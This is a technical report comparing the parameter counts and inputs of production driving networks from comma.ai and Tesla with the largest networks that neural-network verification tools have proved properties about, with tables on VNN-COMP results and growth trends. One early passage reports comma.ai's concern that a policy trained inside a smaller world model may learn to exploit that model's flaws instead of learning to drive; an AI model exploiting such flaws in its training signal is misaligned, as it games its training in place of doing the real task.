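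The network's design has changed more than its size. In late 2023, comma.ai replaced EfficientNet with FastViT, which combines convolutions with the attention layers of a transformer. Version 0.9.6 made the network output the desired curvature of the car's path directly, and the next release, *openpilot 0.9.7*, fed the previous prediction back in as an input. In version 0.10.0, dated 21 August 2025 in comma.ai's *Releases* list, the company trained the network to plan the path itself and removed a hand-coded planner from the experimental driving mode.

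Comma.ai trains the driving policy in version 0.11 inside a world model, a much larger network that generates realistic driving video in response to steering and acceleration. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The world model has 2 billion parameters, and the network that compresses its images has another 150 million. Both are used only for training and do not run in the car. The company expects that larger policies trained this way will eventually need larger world models, because a policy larger than its world model may learn to exploit that model's flaws instead of learning to drive.

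The jump to 1 billion parameters came with new hardware. *openpilot 0.9.9*, from June 2025, let owners plug a desktop graphics processor into the device, although no driving model used it yet. In August 2026, comma.ai began selling a $799 kit with an AMD Radeon RX 9060. The company announced the 1-billion-parameter model for version 0.11.2 and said it needs 100 times as much computation as the model that runs on the device itself. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model takes up 2 GB, a quarter of the card's memory. Comma.ai plans to concentrate on models of this class, so its smaller networks may soon be a poor guide to its best ones.

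### Layers that are hard to verify

The 2022 network was already hard to verify. In the published EfficientNet-B2 design, the first convolution halves the image's width and height and produces 32 channels. A 256×128 input therefore produces 32 × 64 × 128 = 262,144 activations, more than twice the number of ReLUs in the largest steering network that Ghalan and colleagues verified. EfficientNet also replaces ReLU with Swish, a smooth curve, and a GRU multiplies the outputs of two other curves.

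Branch and bound is less effective on smooth functions like Swish than on ReLU, which is made of linear pieces. Each split of Swish's input range tightens the bounds but never makes the function exactly linear, so no fixed number of splits guarantees that the tool reaches an answer.

Attention adds another difficulty because its weights depend on the image, whereas a convolution's are fixed. An attention layer computes its weights by multiplying pairs of activations, then uses them to mix other activations, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain values. Suppose a and b both lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1 for ab, but if a and b are always equal, the product is a square and can't be negative. In an attention layer both values come from the same images, so the dependency problem can make interval bounds much too wide.

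Both of openpilot's driving networks use attention. The policy is a small transformer, and *openpilot 0.10.3* changed its attention so that each moment can draw only on earlier ones. All of these operations can be verified in principle. Some tools can bound smooth curves and attention, and VNN-COMP has included small vision transformers. Openpilot is hard to verify because it combines such layers with tens of millions of parameters and two seconds of images. A property that lets every frame change covers at least 10 × 196,608 values, or nearly 2 million.

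Because openpilot is divided into two networks, a verifier could check the policy network on its own, which is a smaller problem. The policy receives ten frames of 1,024 numbers, or 10,240 inputs, and the verifier could start from a range for those numbers instead of from pixels. Cheng and colleagues did much the same with the last layers of Audi's network. As with their proof, one for openpilot would depend on a monitor in the car.

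### What a proof would have to cover

No one appears to have published a proof of any property of openpilot's driving networks. comma.ai's *openpilot* repository is public under the permissive MIT licence, so secrecy is not the reason. Anyone could propose one of the networks as a VNN-COMP benchmark, but the organisers advise against benchmarks that every tool would fail.

A useful property would have to concern an output that affects how the car drives. Openpilot still detects lane lines and road edges, but *openpilot 0.11* explains that the software only displays them and does not use them to steer. A proof that the detected lane lines stay in place in fog would therefore not verify the steering. Detecting a vehicle ahead matters more because, in the standard driving mode, Chill, separate software combines that detection with radar to set the following distance. In Experimental mode, the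 policy also controls the speed.

The policy's main output, curvature, is simple enough that a precise property can be stated for it. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the path, and a constant error κ shifts a car travelling at speed v sideways by about ½κv²t² after t seconds. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), an error of 0.0004 per metre gives ½ × 0.0004 × 30² = 0.18 metres after one second and 0.72 metres after two. An engineer could choose a tolerable shift, convert it to a limit on curvature error and use a verifier to try to prove that small changes to the images never push the error past that limit, although this would still be an open-loop property.

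Comma.ai's safety case doesn't need such a proof. A separate microcontroller, the panda, sits between the device and the car and blocks commands outside fixed limits. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, even the strongest steering it permits takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 metre sideways. Braking or pressing cancel ends openpilot's control. The panda runs ordinary C code, which comma.ai checks with conventional methods, including mutation testing, where engineers plant errors in the code to see whether the tests catch them. The limits hold whatever the network computes, but the network can still steer wrongly within them, and the driver has to prevent that.

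Testing provides other assurance for the network. Chen and colleagues drove with openpilot in Shanghai and ran both Supercombo and their own version on recorded drives. Both networks predicted the path well on highways but not on city streets.

### How typical openpilot is

Recent driver-assistance systems probably use models larger than the 33-million-parameter one, which runs on a phone chip. The 1-billion-parameter model may be a better guide to what fits in a modern car with a powerful onboard computer, since comma.ai says its device with the new graphics card has computing power similar to Tesla's HW4 computer. Openpilot also relies on the driver to catch its mistakes, which a driverless robotaxi cannot do.

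Openpilot is a competitive product despite its small network. Chen and colleagues note that in 2020 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, ranked the comma two, a device that runs openpilot, first among 18 driver-assistance systems, ahead of Tesla, Cadillac and Ford. Cars with older or simpler lane-keeping systems may well run smaller networks, so openpilot's size is not a lower limit for every vehicle.

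## What do carmakers and robotaxi companies disclose about their models?

Tesla's newest driving network has about 10 billion parameters, according to second-hand press reports of a remark by the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. That is ten times the size of openpilot's largest model and about 300 times the size of the one that runs on comma.ai's own device. Outsiders can't check the figure because Tesla, unlike comma.ai, doesn't publish its networks.

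Tesla's figures can't be applied to other companies, because Waymo, Mobileye, Wayve, Nvidia's carmaker customers and the Chinese makers XPeng and Li Auto use different computers and often different sensors. This report leaves open how large the models in their vehicles are, though some of these companies may have disclosed it.

### From 48 networks to one

Tesla's most detailed written statement about its models is several years old. InsideEVs' *What's Behind Tesla's Neural Network For Autopilot And Self-Driving?* quotes it from the company's website, when Tesla had nearly 1 million cars on the road. A full build of Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, consisted of 48 networks that took 70,000 GPU hours to train, or eight years on a single graphics processor. Together they output 1,000 tensors (arrays of numbers) at each time step, so the total count of numbers could be far higher.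 The statement doesn't include a parameter count, and training time is a poor guide to network size because it also depends on the amount of data.

Some of the 48 networks processed one camera's image at a time to label pixels, detect objects and estimate depth. Verification researchers also study the first two tasks. Other networks took video from all the cameras and produced a top-down map of the road layout, fixed structures and objects in three dimensions. Robustness is harder to define for these networks because a pedestrian can appear in two cameras at once, and a realistic property has to describe how both images change together.

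Tesla's cars of that period reportedly had eight 1280×960-pixel cameras. With one brightness value per pixel, one frame from each camera gives a total of 8 × 1280 × 960 = 9.8 million values, 50 times as many as openpilot's two road images at their newer size. With three colour channels, the total is 29.5 million. The networks may have received smaller images than the cameras recorded, so both totals are upper limits on their input from a single moment.

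*Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), a three-hour public presentation in August 2021, still covered vision separately from planning and control. The vision part addressed how to tell whether a temporarily hidden object is still there. A network that processes one image at a time cannot do this, but one that processes video can use earlier frames in which the object was visible. A proof about a video network has to cover sequences of images.

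By 2023 the outputs had changed again. In *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023), a talk at a computer-vision conference, Elluswamy covered occupancy networks, a generative model of lanes and work on a general world model. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which contain something. It can report an obstacle that belongs to no known class, such as a fallen load. A safety property for such a network could be that no occupied cell in the car's path may be reported as free. This is in one respect simpler to state than a safety property for a detector, because it needs no class label or measure of box overlap. But it still requires knowing which cells are actually occupied in every permitted input.

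Tesla then stopped separating perception from planning. Until 2024, hand-written rules turned the networks' outputs into driving decisions. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, reports that the company replaced these rules with an end-to-end network, first for city streets and at the end of September 2024 for highways. Customers have to supervise the system, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (FSD).

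Elluswamy has defended this design against the modular one, which he says most competitors use. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his argument that a network can learn subtle value judgments from examples of real driving. This may well be an advantage on the road, but it complicates verification, because a verifier needs a written condition on the output, and learning judgments from examples is attractive because nobody has to write them down.

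In July 2026, Elluswamy described Tesla's approach as pixels in and controls out, according to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026). The network still has distinct parts, including a vision encoder that turns camera images into an internal description of the scene. Release notes quoted in Faisal's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (2026) describe an upgraded encoder, which Tesla trained on millions of internet videos and also uses in Optimus, its humanoid robot. Engineers with access to the network could in principle limit verification to the layers after the encoder, as Cheng and colleagues did with Audi's network.

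### The tenfold increase

Musk has attributed a tenfold increase in parameters to two different versions of FSD. He first said that version 14 would have about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. Tesla released version 14 in October 2025, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Teslarati reported that Musk said in April 2026 that version 15 would use a large model with roughly ten times the parameters of the smaller one then in wide use. According to the enthusiast site TeslaMagz, Musk confirmed that version 14.3 was not the model with the tenfold increase.

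Most likely, one planned enlargement slipped from version 14 to version 15. Elluswamy later put the growth at about 1 billion to about 10 billion parameters, according to *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If Tesla had made both tenfold steps, version 13 would have had only about 100 million parameters. Elluswamy's figures agree with Musk's ratio, but this is weak confirmation because both men work for Tesla and are probably repeating the same internal number.

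Version 15 reached its first customers on 21 November 2026, and Faisal reports that Tesla planned a wider release for December. Tesla's robotaxis had been running an early version since at least July. Elluswamy said it contained 40% of the planned improvements at that point. He did not say whether these included the larger network, so it isn't clear when a model with 10 billion parameters first drove passengers without a human supervisor.

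Tesla's evidence that these models are safe is statistical. Elluswamy said in July that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles (610,000 km) unsupervised without a major accident. Even if that count is right, it shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of major accidents is below about one per 127,000 miles. Tesla also claims that version 15 reduces critical interventions, where a human has to take over for safety, by a factor of 25. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company does not give the starting rate. Faisal cites Electrek's estimate of about 50,000 miles between critical interventions for the new version, which implies about 2,000 for the old one.

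### A second network for the screen

The figure of 1 billion parameters that has also circulated since the launch refers to a different network. Version 15 has a display named Reality View, which shows the car and its surroundings from a virtual camera above the road. *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model generates this picture as video. It runs at 36 frames per second, according to DonanımHaber's *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor*.

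钛媒体's *四大工程秘密* describes Tesla's display as detailed enough to include roadside buildings and the lights on trees. The display is not a reliable record of what the driving network has recognised. Tesla may feed both from the same vision encoder, but a pedestrian can appear correctly on the screen without influencing the steering. Similarly, the lane lines that openpilot displays may not influence its steering.

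### What the car's computer allows

When a company doesn't disclose its model's parameter count, the memory of the car's computer gives an upper bound. A memory of M bytes can hold at most M / b parameters if each takes b bytes.

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second, usually sets a lower ceiling on the number of parameters. A network with billions of parameters doesn't fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so the processor must reread the weights for each frame. At f frames per second, b bytes per parameter and a bandwidth of W bytes per second, the processor can use at most W / (f × b) parameters per frame.

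The table applies both formulas to a computer with 16 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 200 GB per second, running at 36 frames per second. These are round numbers for illustration, not the specifications of Tesla's or any other computer.

| Numeric format | Bytes per parameter | Limit from memory | Limit from bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 8 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 8 bits | 1 | 16 billion | 5.6 billion |
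| 4 bits | 0.5 | 32 billion | 11.1 billion |

On this computer, a network of 10 billion parameters would fit in memory at 8 bits per parameter but could run at most 20 times a second. At 4 bits, it could just keep up with 36 frames a second. The numeric format alone changes the estimate by a factor of four, so the estimate for a car whose format is unknown has to be a wide range.

The real network can be much smaller than the ceiling, because the memory also has to hold activations, the operating system and any other networks, and the processor needs time for the calculations themselves. Comma.ai's largest model, for example, would fill only a quarter of its graphics card's memory at 16 bits per weight. The bandwidth ceiling limits only the number of weights that the processor reads for every frame. Networks known as mixtures of experts use a different fraction of their weights for each input,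 so their total number of weights can exceed the bandwidth ceiling, though not the memory ceiling.

Tesla's display network can be used to check the 10 billion figure. IT之家 reports that the chip in Tesla's current car computer, AI4 (or HW4), has three neural-network accelerators, which Tesla calls TRIP. Musk said that Reality View uses half the capacity of one of them. A network ten times as large that used each weight equally often would need five accelerators, but the chip has only two and a half left. Unless Tesla spreads the driving network over a second chip, that network must therefore use its weights, on average, no more than half as often as the display network does. It could run at a lower frame rate, apply each weight at fewer positions in the image, or leave part of the network idle for each frame.

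This calculation assumes that the accelerators run both networks with the same efficiency, which is uncertain. According to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026), Musk told Tesla's shareholders that FSD software on AI4 had become about ten times as efficient since early 2025 and that Tesla had not yet reached the chip's limit. He seems not to have defined efficiency, but a gain that large would explain how a network ten times larger fits on the same chip. It would also mean that an estimate from early 2025, based on how well the software then used the hardware, was far too low.

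Published figures for the chip's speed are less useful. IT之家 gives an estimate of 300 to 500 trillion operations per second, based on leaked specifications, and says that AI4 has about five times the computing power of the previous computer. But the changes it lists, from two accelerators to three and from 2 to 2.2 GHz, account for a factor of only 1.65. Either the rest comes from changes inside the accelerators, or the factor of five is too high.

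AI4 will probably remain the most powerful chip in Tesla's cars for some time. Its successor, AI5, should have about ten times the raw computing power, but EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026) reports that Tesla will first use it in Optimus robots and training clusters.

The next table grades the Tesla figures by their origin.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
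|---|---|---|
| Early Autopilot | 48 networks, 1,000 tensors per time step | Published by Tesla |
| Cameras in older cars | Eight, at 1280×960 pixels | Reported, not confirmed by a Tesla document |
| Driving network before version 15 | About 1 billion parameters | Stated by Elluswamy, reported second-hand |
| Driving network in version 15 | About 10 billion parameters | Stated by Elluswamy, reported second-hand; Musk gave the same ratio |
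| Reality View network | 1 billion parameters, 36 frames per second | Press reports of Musk's explanation |
| AI4 computer | 300 to 500 trillion operations per second | Estimated from leaked specifications |
| Numeric format and frame rate of the version 15 driving network | None | Unknown |

### Models that stay out of the car

Companies also use driving models in their data centres to label recordings, simulate traffic and sensors, or train the smaller network that does the driving. These models can be much larger than the one that drives. For example, comma.ai's world model is about 60 times the size of the model that runs on its device. The published size of a company's "driving model" is therefore of little use for this comparison unless it is clear whether the model runs in the vehicle or in a data centre.

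Waymo's research model EMMA illustrates the newest change in the task. In undated slides, Vanhoucke describes it as a large multimodal model (one that accepts both images and text) based on Google's Gemini. It takes camera images, a command such as "turn left", the car's recent motion and any other context that can be put into words, and it outputs a trajectory. The slides do not show that EMMA runs in Waymo's robotaxis, so EMMA is not evidence of the size of the network that does.

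The same slides give examples of what language adds. In one, a model is given a question about whether a car may park at a certain spot on a Wednesday at 4 pm, and it answers from the parking sign that the car may park for up to an hour. In another, a model is given a scene with emergency responders on the road, and its output is to slow down, prepare to stop and follow their instructions. An earlier perception network would have needed a separate output for each situation.

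Robustness as VNN-COMP usually defines it does not apply to such a model, because text cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can change by 1/255. Replacing "left" with "right" should change the trajectory completely. A verifier could hold the text fixed and vary only the pixels, but the proof would then cover only one command and one description of the situation. It would have to be repeated for every other wording the car might receive.

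## How wide is the gap, and how has it changed since 2017?

Tesla's newest driving network has about 72 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16, the largest network in VNN-COMP. The network on comma.ai's device has a quarter as many as VGGNet-16. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of the gap, so the next table adds the input, the output and the kind of guarantee. The results for the first four networks come from the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

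| Network | Parameters | Input values | Cameras × frames | Output | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | None | 5 scores | All 186 instances solved, 139 of them proofs |
| Largest traffic-sign classifier in VNN-COMP | 1.8 million | 12,288 | 1 × 1 | 43 scores | Counterexamples only |
| Cut-down YOLO detector | Unclear | 8,112 | 1 × 1 | 21,125 numbers | Proof in 66 of 72 instances |
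| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 1 × 1 | 1,000 scores | Proof in all 18 instances |
| HRNetV2 (street scenes) | 65.9 million | 6.3 million | 1 × 1 | One label per pixel | Probabilistic |
| openpilot, on the device | About 33 million | 196,608 per step | 2 × 10 | Curvature and acceleration | None known |
| openpilot, on a desktop graphics card | 1 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Driving path or commands | None known |
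| Tesla, older cars | Undisclosed | Up to 29.5 million per moment | 8 × several | Objects, lanes, 3D map | None known |
| Tesla, version 15 | About 10 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Driving commands | None known |

The YOLO detector has no usable parameter count. The competition's size table lists it with 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 varied inputs, but its input image has 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values. The same input range appears in the entry for NN4Sys, a set of networks for databases and video streaming, so someone probably copied part of that row by mistake.

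### The input ratio, step by step

The largest traffic-sign classifier takes a 64×64 colour image, which has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. One 1280×960 colour image from an older Tesla's camera has 3,686,400 values, 300 times as many. Eight such cameras together produce 2,400 times as many, or 800 times as many if they deliver one brightness value per pixel instead of three colour values.

These ratios are upper limits because they use the cameras' full resolution. Openpilot's input is better documented and much smaller. At the newer input size, its two road cameras supply 16 times as many values as the traffic-sign image, compared with 64 times as many in the older layout. A property that also lets the last ten frames vary would raise the lower ratio from 16 to 160.

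Tools can already handle large inputs when they only have to find a failure. One benchmark from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, lets 1.2 million values vary, about six times as many as openpilot's road input contains at the newer size. Four tools solved all six of its instances in 2026. Every instance had a counterexample, so the results don't show that a proof is feasible at this size.

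### Three meanings of "verified"

Under the loosest definition, a network counts as verified if any property of it has been proved. The largest such network is VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in 2026, proved all 18 VGGNet-16 properties.

A stricter definition requires a deterministic proof in which every pixel may change. VGGNet-16 may still qualify, because some of its properties let all 150,528 input values change. α,β-CROWN needed more than 1,000 seconds for each of three of the 18 proofs and less than 30 for each of the others, so those three probably allow the most values to vary. But Ladner and colleagues don't state the perturbation radius. If it is far below one brightness step, the proof covers no image that an ordinary 8-bit camera could distinguish from the original.

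At a radius of at least 1/255, the largest candidates are the CNN-7 networks, which are new to the competition in 2026. In the usual form of this design, the last convolution outputs 32,768 values (128 channels of 16×16), which the next layer connects to 512 neurons. That layer has 16.8 million of the network's roughly 17 million weights. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, α,β-CROWN proved robustness at 1/255 for 27.8% of 10,000 test images with the standard version and 28.4% with a wider one. Even without perturbation, these networks classify only about 42% of the images correctly, although their developers used some of the best training methods for provable robustness.

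The strictest definition requires a proof about a road-scene network. The best documented example in the competition is a small sign detector in the CCTSDB benchmark, which has about 100,000 parameters and two varied inputs. Tools proved 11 of its 39 properties and falsified the other 28. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters, but their images are synthetic, and the results don't show whether the largest network is among those with a proof. The simulated steering networks of Ghalan and colleagues have up to 101,888 ReLUs, but their parameter counts can't be calculated without the layer sizes.

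The next table divides the size of each production model by the largest network that meets each definition.

| What counts as verified | Largest network | openpilot on the device (33 million) | openpilot on a graphics card (1 billion) | Tesla version 15 (10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any proved property | 138 million | 0.24 | 7 | 72 |
| Proof with every pixel varied by at least 1/255 | About 17 million | 2 | 58 | 580 |
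| Proof about a road-scene network | About 100,000 | 330 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The choice of definition affects the ratios more than the choice of production model. Going from the loosest definition to the strictest multiplies every ratio by 1,380, while going from openpilot's small model to Tesla's large one multiplies it by 300. The bottom row is the most relevant to what verification can offer a carmaker today. Even that row understates the gap, because a proof that varies only two inputs is much weaker than one that lets the whole image change.

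If a probabilistic guarantee is enough, the gap is far smaller. Hashemi and colleagues analysed HRNetV2 on full-size street scenes. That network has twice as many parameters as openpilot's on-device model, but Tesla's newest network is 150 times as large as HRNetV2.

### Growth since 2017

Histories of neural network verification usually start with ACAS Xu, whose networks each have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The 2017 paper on the tool Reluplex introduced the ten ACAS Xu properties that VNN-COMP still uses. The next table lists the largest network in each competition.

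| Year | Largest network | Parameters | Largest proof with every input varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 13,000, with 5 inputs |
| 2020 and 2021 | Smaller than VGGNet-16 | Below 138 million | No secure figure |
| 2022 | VGGNet-16 | 138 million | No secure figure |
| 2023 and 2024 | Presumably VGGNet-16, which took part before and after | 138 million | No secure figure |
| 2025 | VGGNet-16 | 138 million | No secure figure |
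| 2026 | VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 138 million at an unstated radius, about 17 million at 1/255 |

The last column would be the better measure of progress, but it has too few data points to show a trend. The competition's size tables list the networks given to the tools, whether or not any tool proved anything about them.

DAVE-2, the steering network that Nvidia tried out in a test car in 2016, is a convenient starting point for the production side, although it was a research prototype. It has about 252,000 parameters, with about 131,000 in its five convolutional layers and 121,000 in its fully connected layers. Its input is one 200×66 image, or 39,600 values, more than three times as many as the 64×64 image above.

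| Date | Network | Parameters | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | DAVE-2 | 252,000 | Test car |
| 2022 | openpilot's Supercombo | About 15 million (estimate) | Customers' cars |
| Mid-2026 | openpilot on the device | About 33 million | Customers' cars |
| August 2026 | openpilot on a desktop graphics card | 1 billion | New option for customers |
| Before version 15 | Tesla's driving network | About 1 billion (second-hand) | Customers' cars |
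| November 2026 | Tesla's version 15 | About 10 billion (second-hand) | First customers |

The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. From ACAS Xu to VGGNet-16, the parameter count grew by a factor of 138,000,000 / 13,000 ≈ 10,600, or 13.4 doublings. Over the 60 months from 2017 to 2022, the count therefore doubled every 4.5 months on average. The table applies the same formula to the other series, with elapsed time measured in whole calendar years.

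| Series | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network in verification, 2017 to 2022 | 10,600-fold | 4.5 months |
| Largest network in verification, 2022 to 2026 | None | No doubling |
| Largest network in verification, 2017 to 2026 | 10,600-fold | 8 months |
| DAVE-2 to Tesla's version 15, 2016 to 2026 | 40,000-fold | 8 months |
| openpilot on the device, 2022 to 2026 | 2.2-fold | 3.5 years |
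| openpilot's largest model, 2022 to 2026 | 67-fold | 8 months |

Each doubling time comes from only two points. The two long series seem to have grown at the same pace, but this depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. The one big jump in the verification series came from a single benchmark, which Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed to "scale up the size of networks being analyzed". The production series starts with a research prototype and ends with a figure from a different company. Tesla's last step, from 1 to 10 billion, would be a doubling every four months if the smaller network arrived with version 14 in October 2025, but a single step at one company is not enough to establish a trend.

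The ratio between the two series has also both risen and fallen. DAVE-2 had 19 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. In 2022, the verified VGGNet-16 was about nine times as large as openpilot's Supercombo, so verification was ahead by this measure. In 2026, Tesla's network is 72 times as large as VGGNet-16. This swing is partly due to which companies disclose their figures. Tesla's networks of 2022 may have been much larger than openpilot's, in which case verification was never ahead of the industry as a whole.

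### Did progress stall after 2022?

The size table in the 2026 report is out of date, so it is weak evidence of a stall. It is almost identical to the one Kaulen and colleagues published for 2025. It still lists seven benchmarks under the extended track, although they had moved to the regular track by 2026, and it omits all five benchmarks added in 2026.

None of these five changes the record for proofs. The CNN-7 networks have well under 138 million parameters, and even a version with every layer twice as wide would have under 70 million. Two benchmarks contain new kinds of questions about ACAS Xu networks, and a third concerns adaptive cruise control. The fifth, smart_turn_multimodal, has a single network and no published description. α,β-CROWN and another tool, Vibecheck, found counterexamples in all 50 of its instances, so it can't have produced a larger proof, whatever the network's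 size.

The largest network in the competition has therefore not grown in four years. The 2026 competition reused all 25 benchmarks from 2025, at least four of them in revised form. Some benchmarks have shrunk since 2022. For example, the α,β-CROWN team kept only two of the four networks it proposed that year for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

There are signs that tools have made progress on networks of constant size. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include seven of the benchmarks in 2025, but at least half did in 2026. These include VGGNet-16, the YOLO detector, the traffic sign benchmark and a set of small vision transformers. The votes are only indirect evidence of progress, since teams can also vote for a benchmark because they find it interesting or because it suits their own tool.

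### Same benchmarks, better tools?

ACAS Xu is the best long-term test because its networks and ten original properties have not changed. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification took from seconds to days per instance, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, took under three seconds to prove each of the first 46 properties that hold. A run that originally took a full day was about 745 times as long as the 2026 limit. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since PyRAT now runs on a graphics processor.

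The change from 2025 to 2026 is harder to interpret because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in the track in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026. On the 16 benchmarks included in both years, it solved 2,615 instances in 2026, only 40 more than the year before. The other 549 came from benchmarks that were new or had moved up into the track.

| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026, same 16 benchmarks | Change |
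|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 2,615 | +40 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 2,319 | −118 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,385 | +293 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 1,776 | −96 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 1,378 | −218 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 1,903 | +802 |

These are counts of solved instances, whether verified or falsified. The competition's scores would be misleading here because they are relative to each year's best tool. *VNN-COMP 2023 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) defines an instance in the same way as the 2025 and 2026 reports, so at least the unit of counting has stayed the same.

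The number of instances a tool solves can change considerably for reasons unrelated to its quality. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, and it ran on the same type of machine, but it solved 118 fewer instances in 2026 than in 2025. The organisers had tightened the check on counterexamples, and 86 of NeuralSAT's answers on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, were counted as wrong, compared with five in the whole track in 2025. Given a change this large, α,β-CROWN's 40 extra results are not clear evidence of progress.

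The best tool, α,β-CROWN, also had little room to improve, since it solved 96.5% of the 2,709 instances in the 16 benchmarks in 2026. SuperSimple, a new tool that its developer kept basic to serve as a baseline, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 regular track, or 46%. Many instances are therefore too easy to show whether the leading tools have improved.

Most of the measurable progress came from lower-ranked tools. NNV solved 73% more instances than in 2025, after its developers released a new version. PyRAT solved 14% more, but it also ran on a machine with a graphics processor, which its 2025 machine lacked. The cGAN, SoundnessBench and NN4Sys benchmarks also changed between the two years, which may explain part of PyRAT's gain but very little of NNV's.

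In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark, taking little more than a second each. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT's result would be a breakthrough if it held up, but the benchmark is unsuited to catching false proofs because its proposers had removed nearly all images for which an attack could find a counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so 123 is the safer figure until someone checks its proofs for the other 77 instances. The benchmark's transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

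### Is the gap narrowing or widening?

The evidence that the gap is narrowing is strongest for networks that stay the same size. Verification time for ACAS Xu fell from days to seconds, and VGGNet-16 now has proofs for all its properties. Openpilot's on-device model only about doubled in size between 2022 and 2026, and it is smaller than a network that verifiers already handle. If many cars keep running models of this size, verification tools could catch up with them while the largest models continue to grow.

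Building a competitive verifier has also become much quicker. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed Vibecheck in two months by having Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it. It came second in 2026 with 3,108 solved instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. So far this approach has reproduced the state of the art without moving far beyond it, but it suggests that new methods could be turned into working tools sooner.

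The gap has arguably widened since 2022. The largest network in VNN-COMP stayed the same size, while comma.ai's models grew from about 15 million parameters to 1 billion, and Tesla's from about 1 billion to about 10 billion. These models also process video and plan the car's path, whereas the competition's image networks still take one picture at a time.

Verification has progressed least on road-scene networks. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark dates from 2023, and in 2026 the tools found counterexamples in 36 of its 45 instances and proved none of the other nine. Outside the competition, the steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified in 2026 are simpler than Nvidia's 2016 design.

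On balance, the gap to the largest driving models has widened since 2022, despite better verification tools. The evidence for smaller production models is more encouraging, but it comes from proofs about networks for photographs and aircraft, and there is no comparable proof for a network that drives a car. VNN-COMP would need to include a proof about a network with 1.4 billion parameters just to restore the ratio of 7 that applied before Tesla's version 15.

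## What stops verifiers from scaling to production networks?

A verifier's run time can double with each additional unstable neuron, and its memory use can grow with the square of the number of pixels. Its bounds also get looser as networks get deeper, so it has to split more neurons. Faster computers help far more with memory than with splitting neurons.

### Worst-case complexity

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed input. Finding such an input, or proving that none exists, is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

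The proof turns any such formula into a network. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "not c" becomes 1 − c, and a clause "a or b or c" becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The result for each clause equals 1 if at least one of its three values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the output condition requires the sum to equal n. A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

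The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, so a typical trained network may be easier to verify. Difficulty also depends on more than size, since a huge network with no unstable neurons needs only a single pass of bound propagation. The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network allow 2^300 combinations of active and inactive states, a number with 91 digits. Yet Katz and colleagues proved one property for 41 of these networks with about 37,000 splits per network. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to fix the states of all the others.

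### Branching

A network with 30 unstable neurons can require a verifier to check 2^30 cases, or about 1.07 billion. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reports a run on a small drone controller that worked through 2.63 billion subproblems in 209,504 seconds, or about 12,600 per second. At that rate, checking every case would take a day for 30 unstable neurons and nearly three years for 40. Image networks are slower to verify. The paper's figures for the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark imply about 190 subproblems per second, so 30 unstable neurons would take about two months.

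Tools avoid checking most of these cases by stopping early. If the bounds settle a case after 10 of the 30 splits, the tool can skip the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of the remaining 20 neurons.

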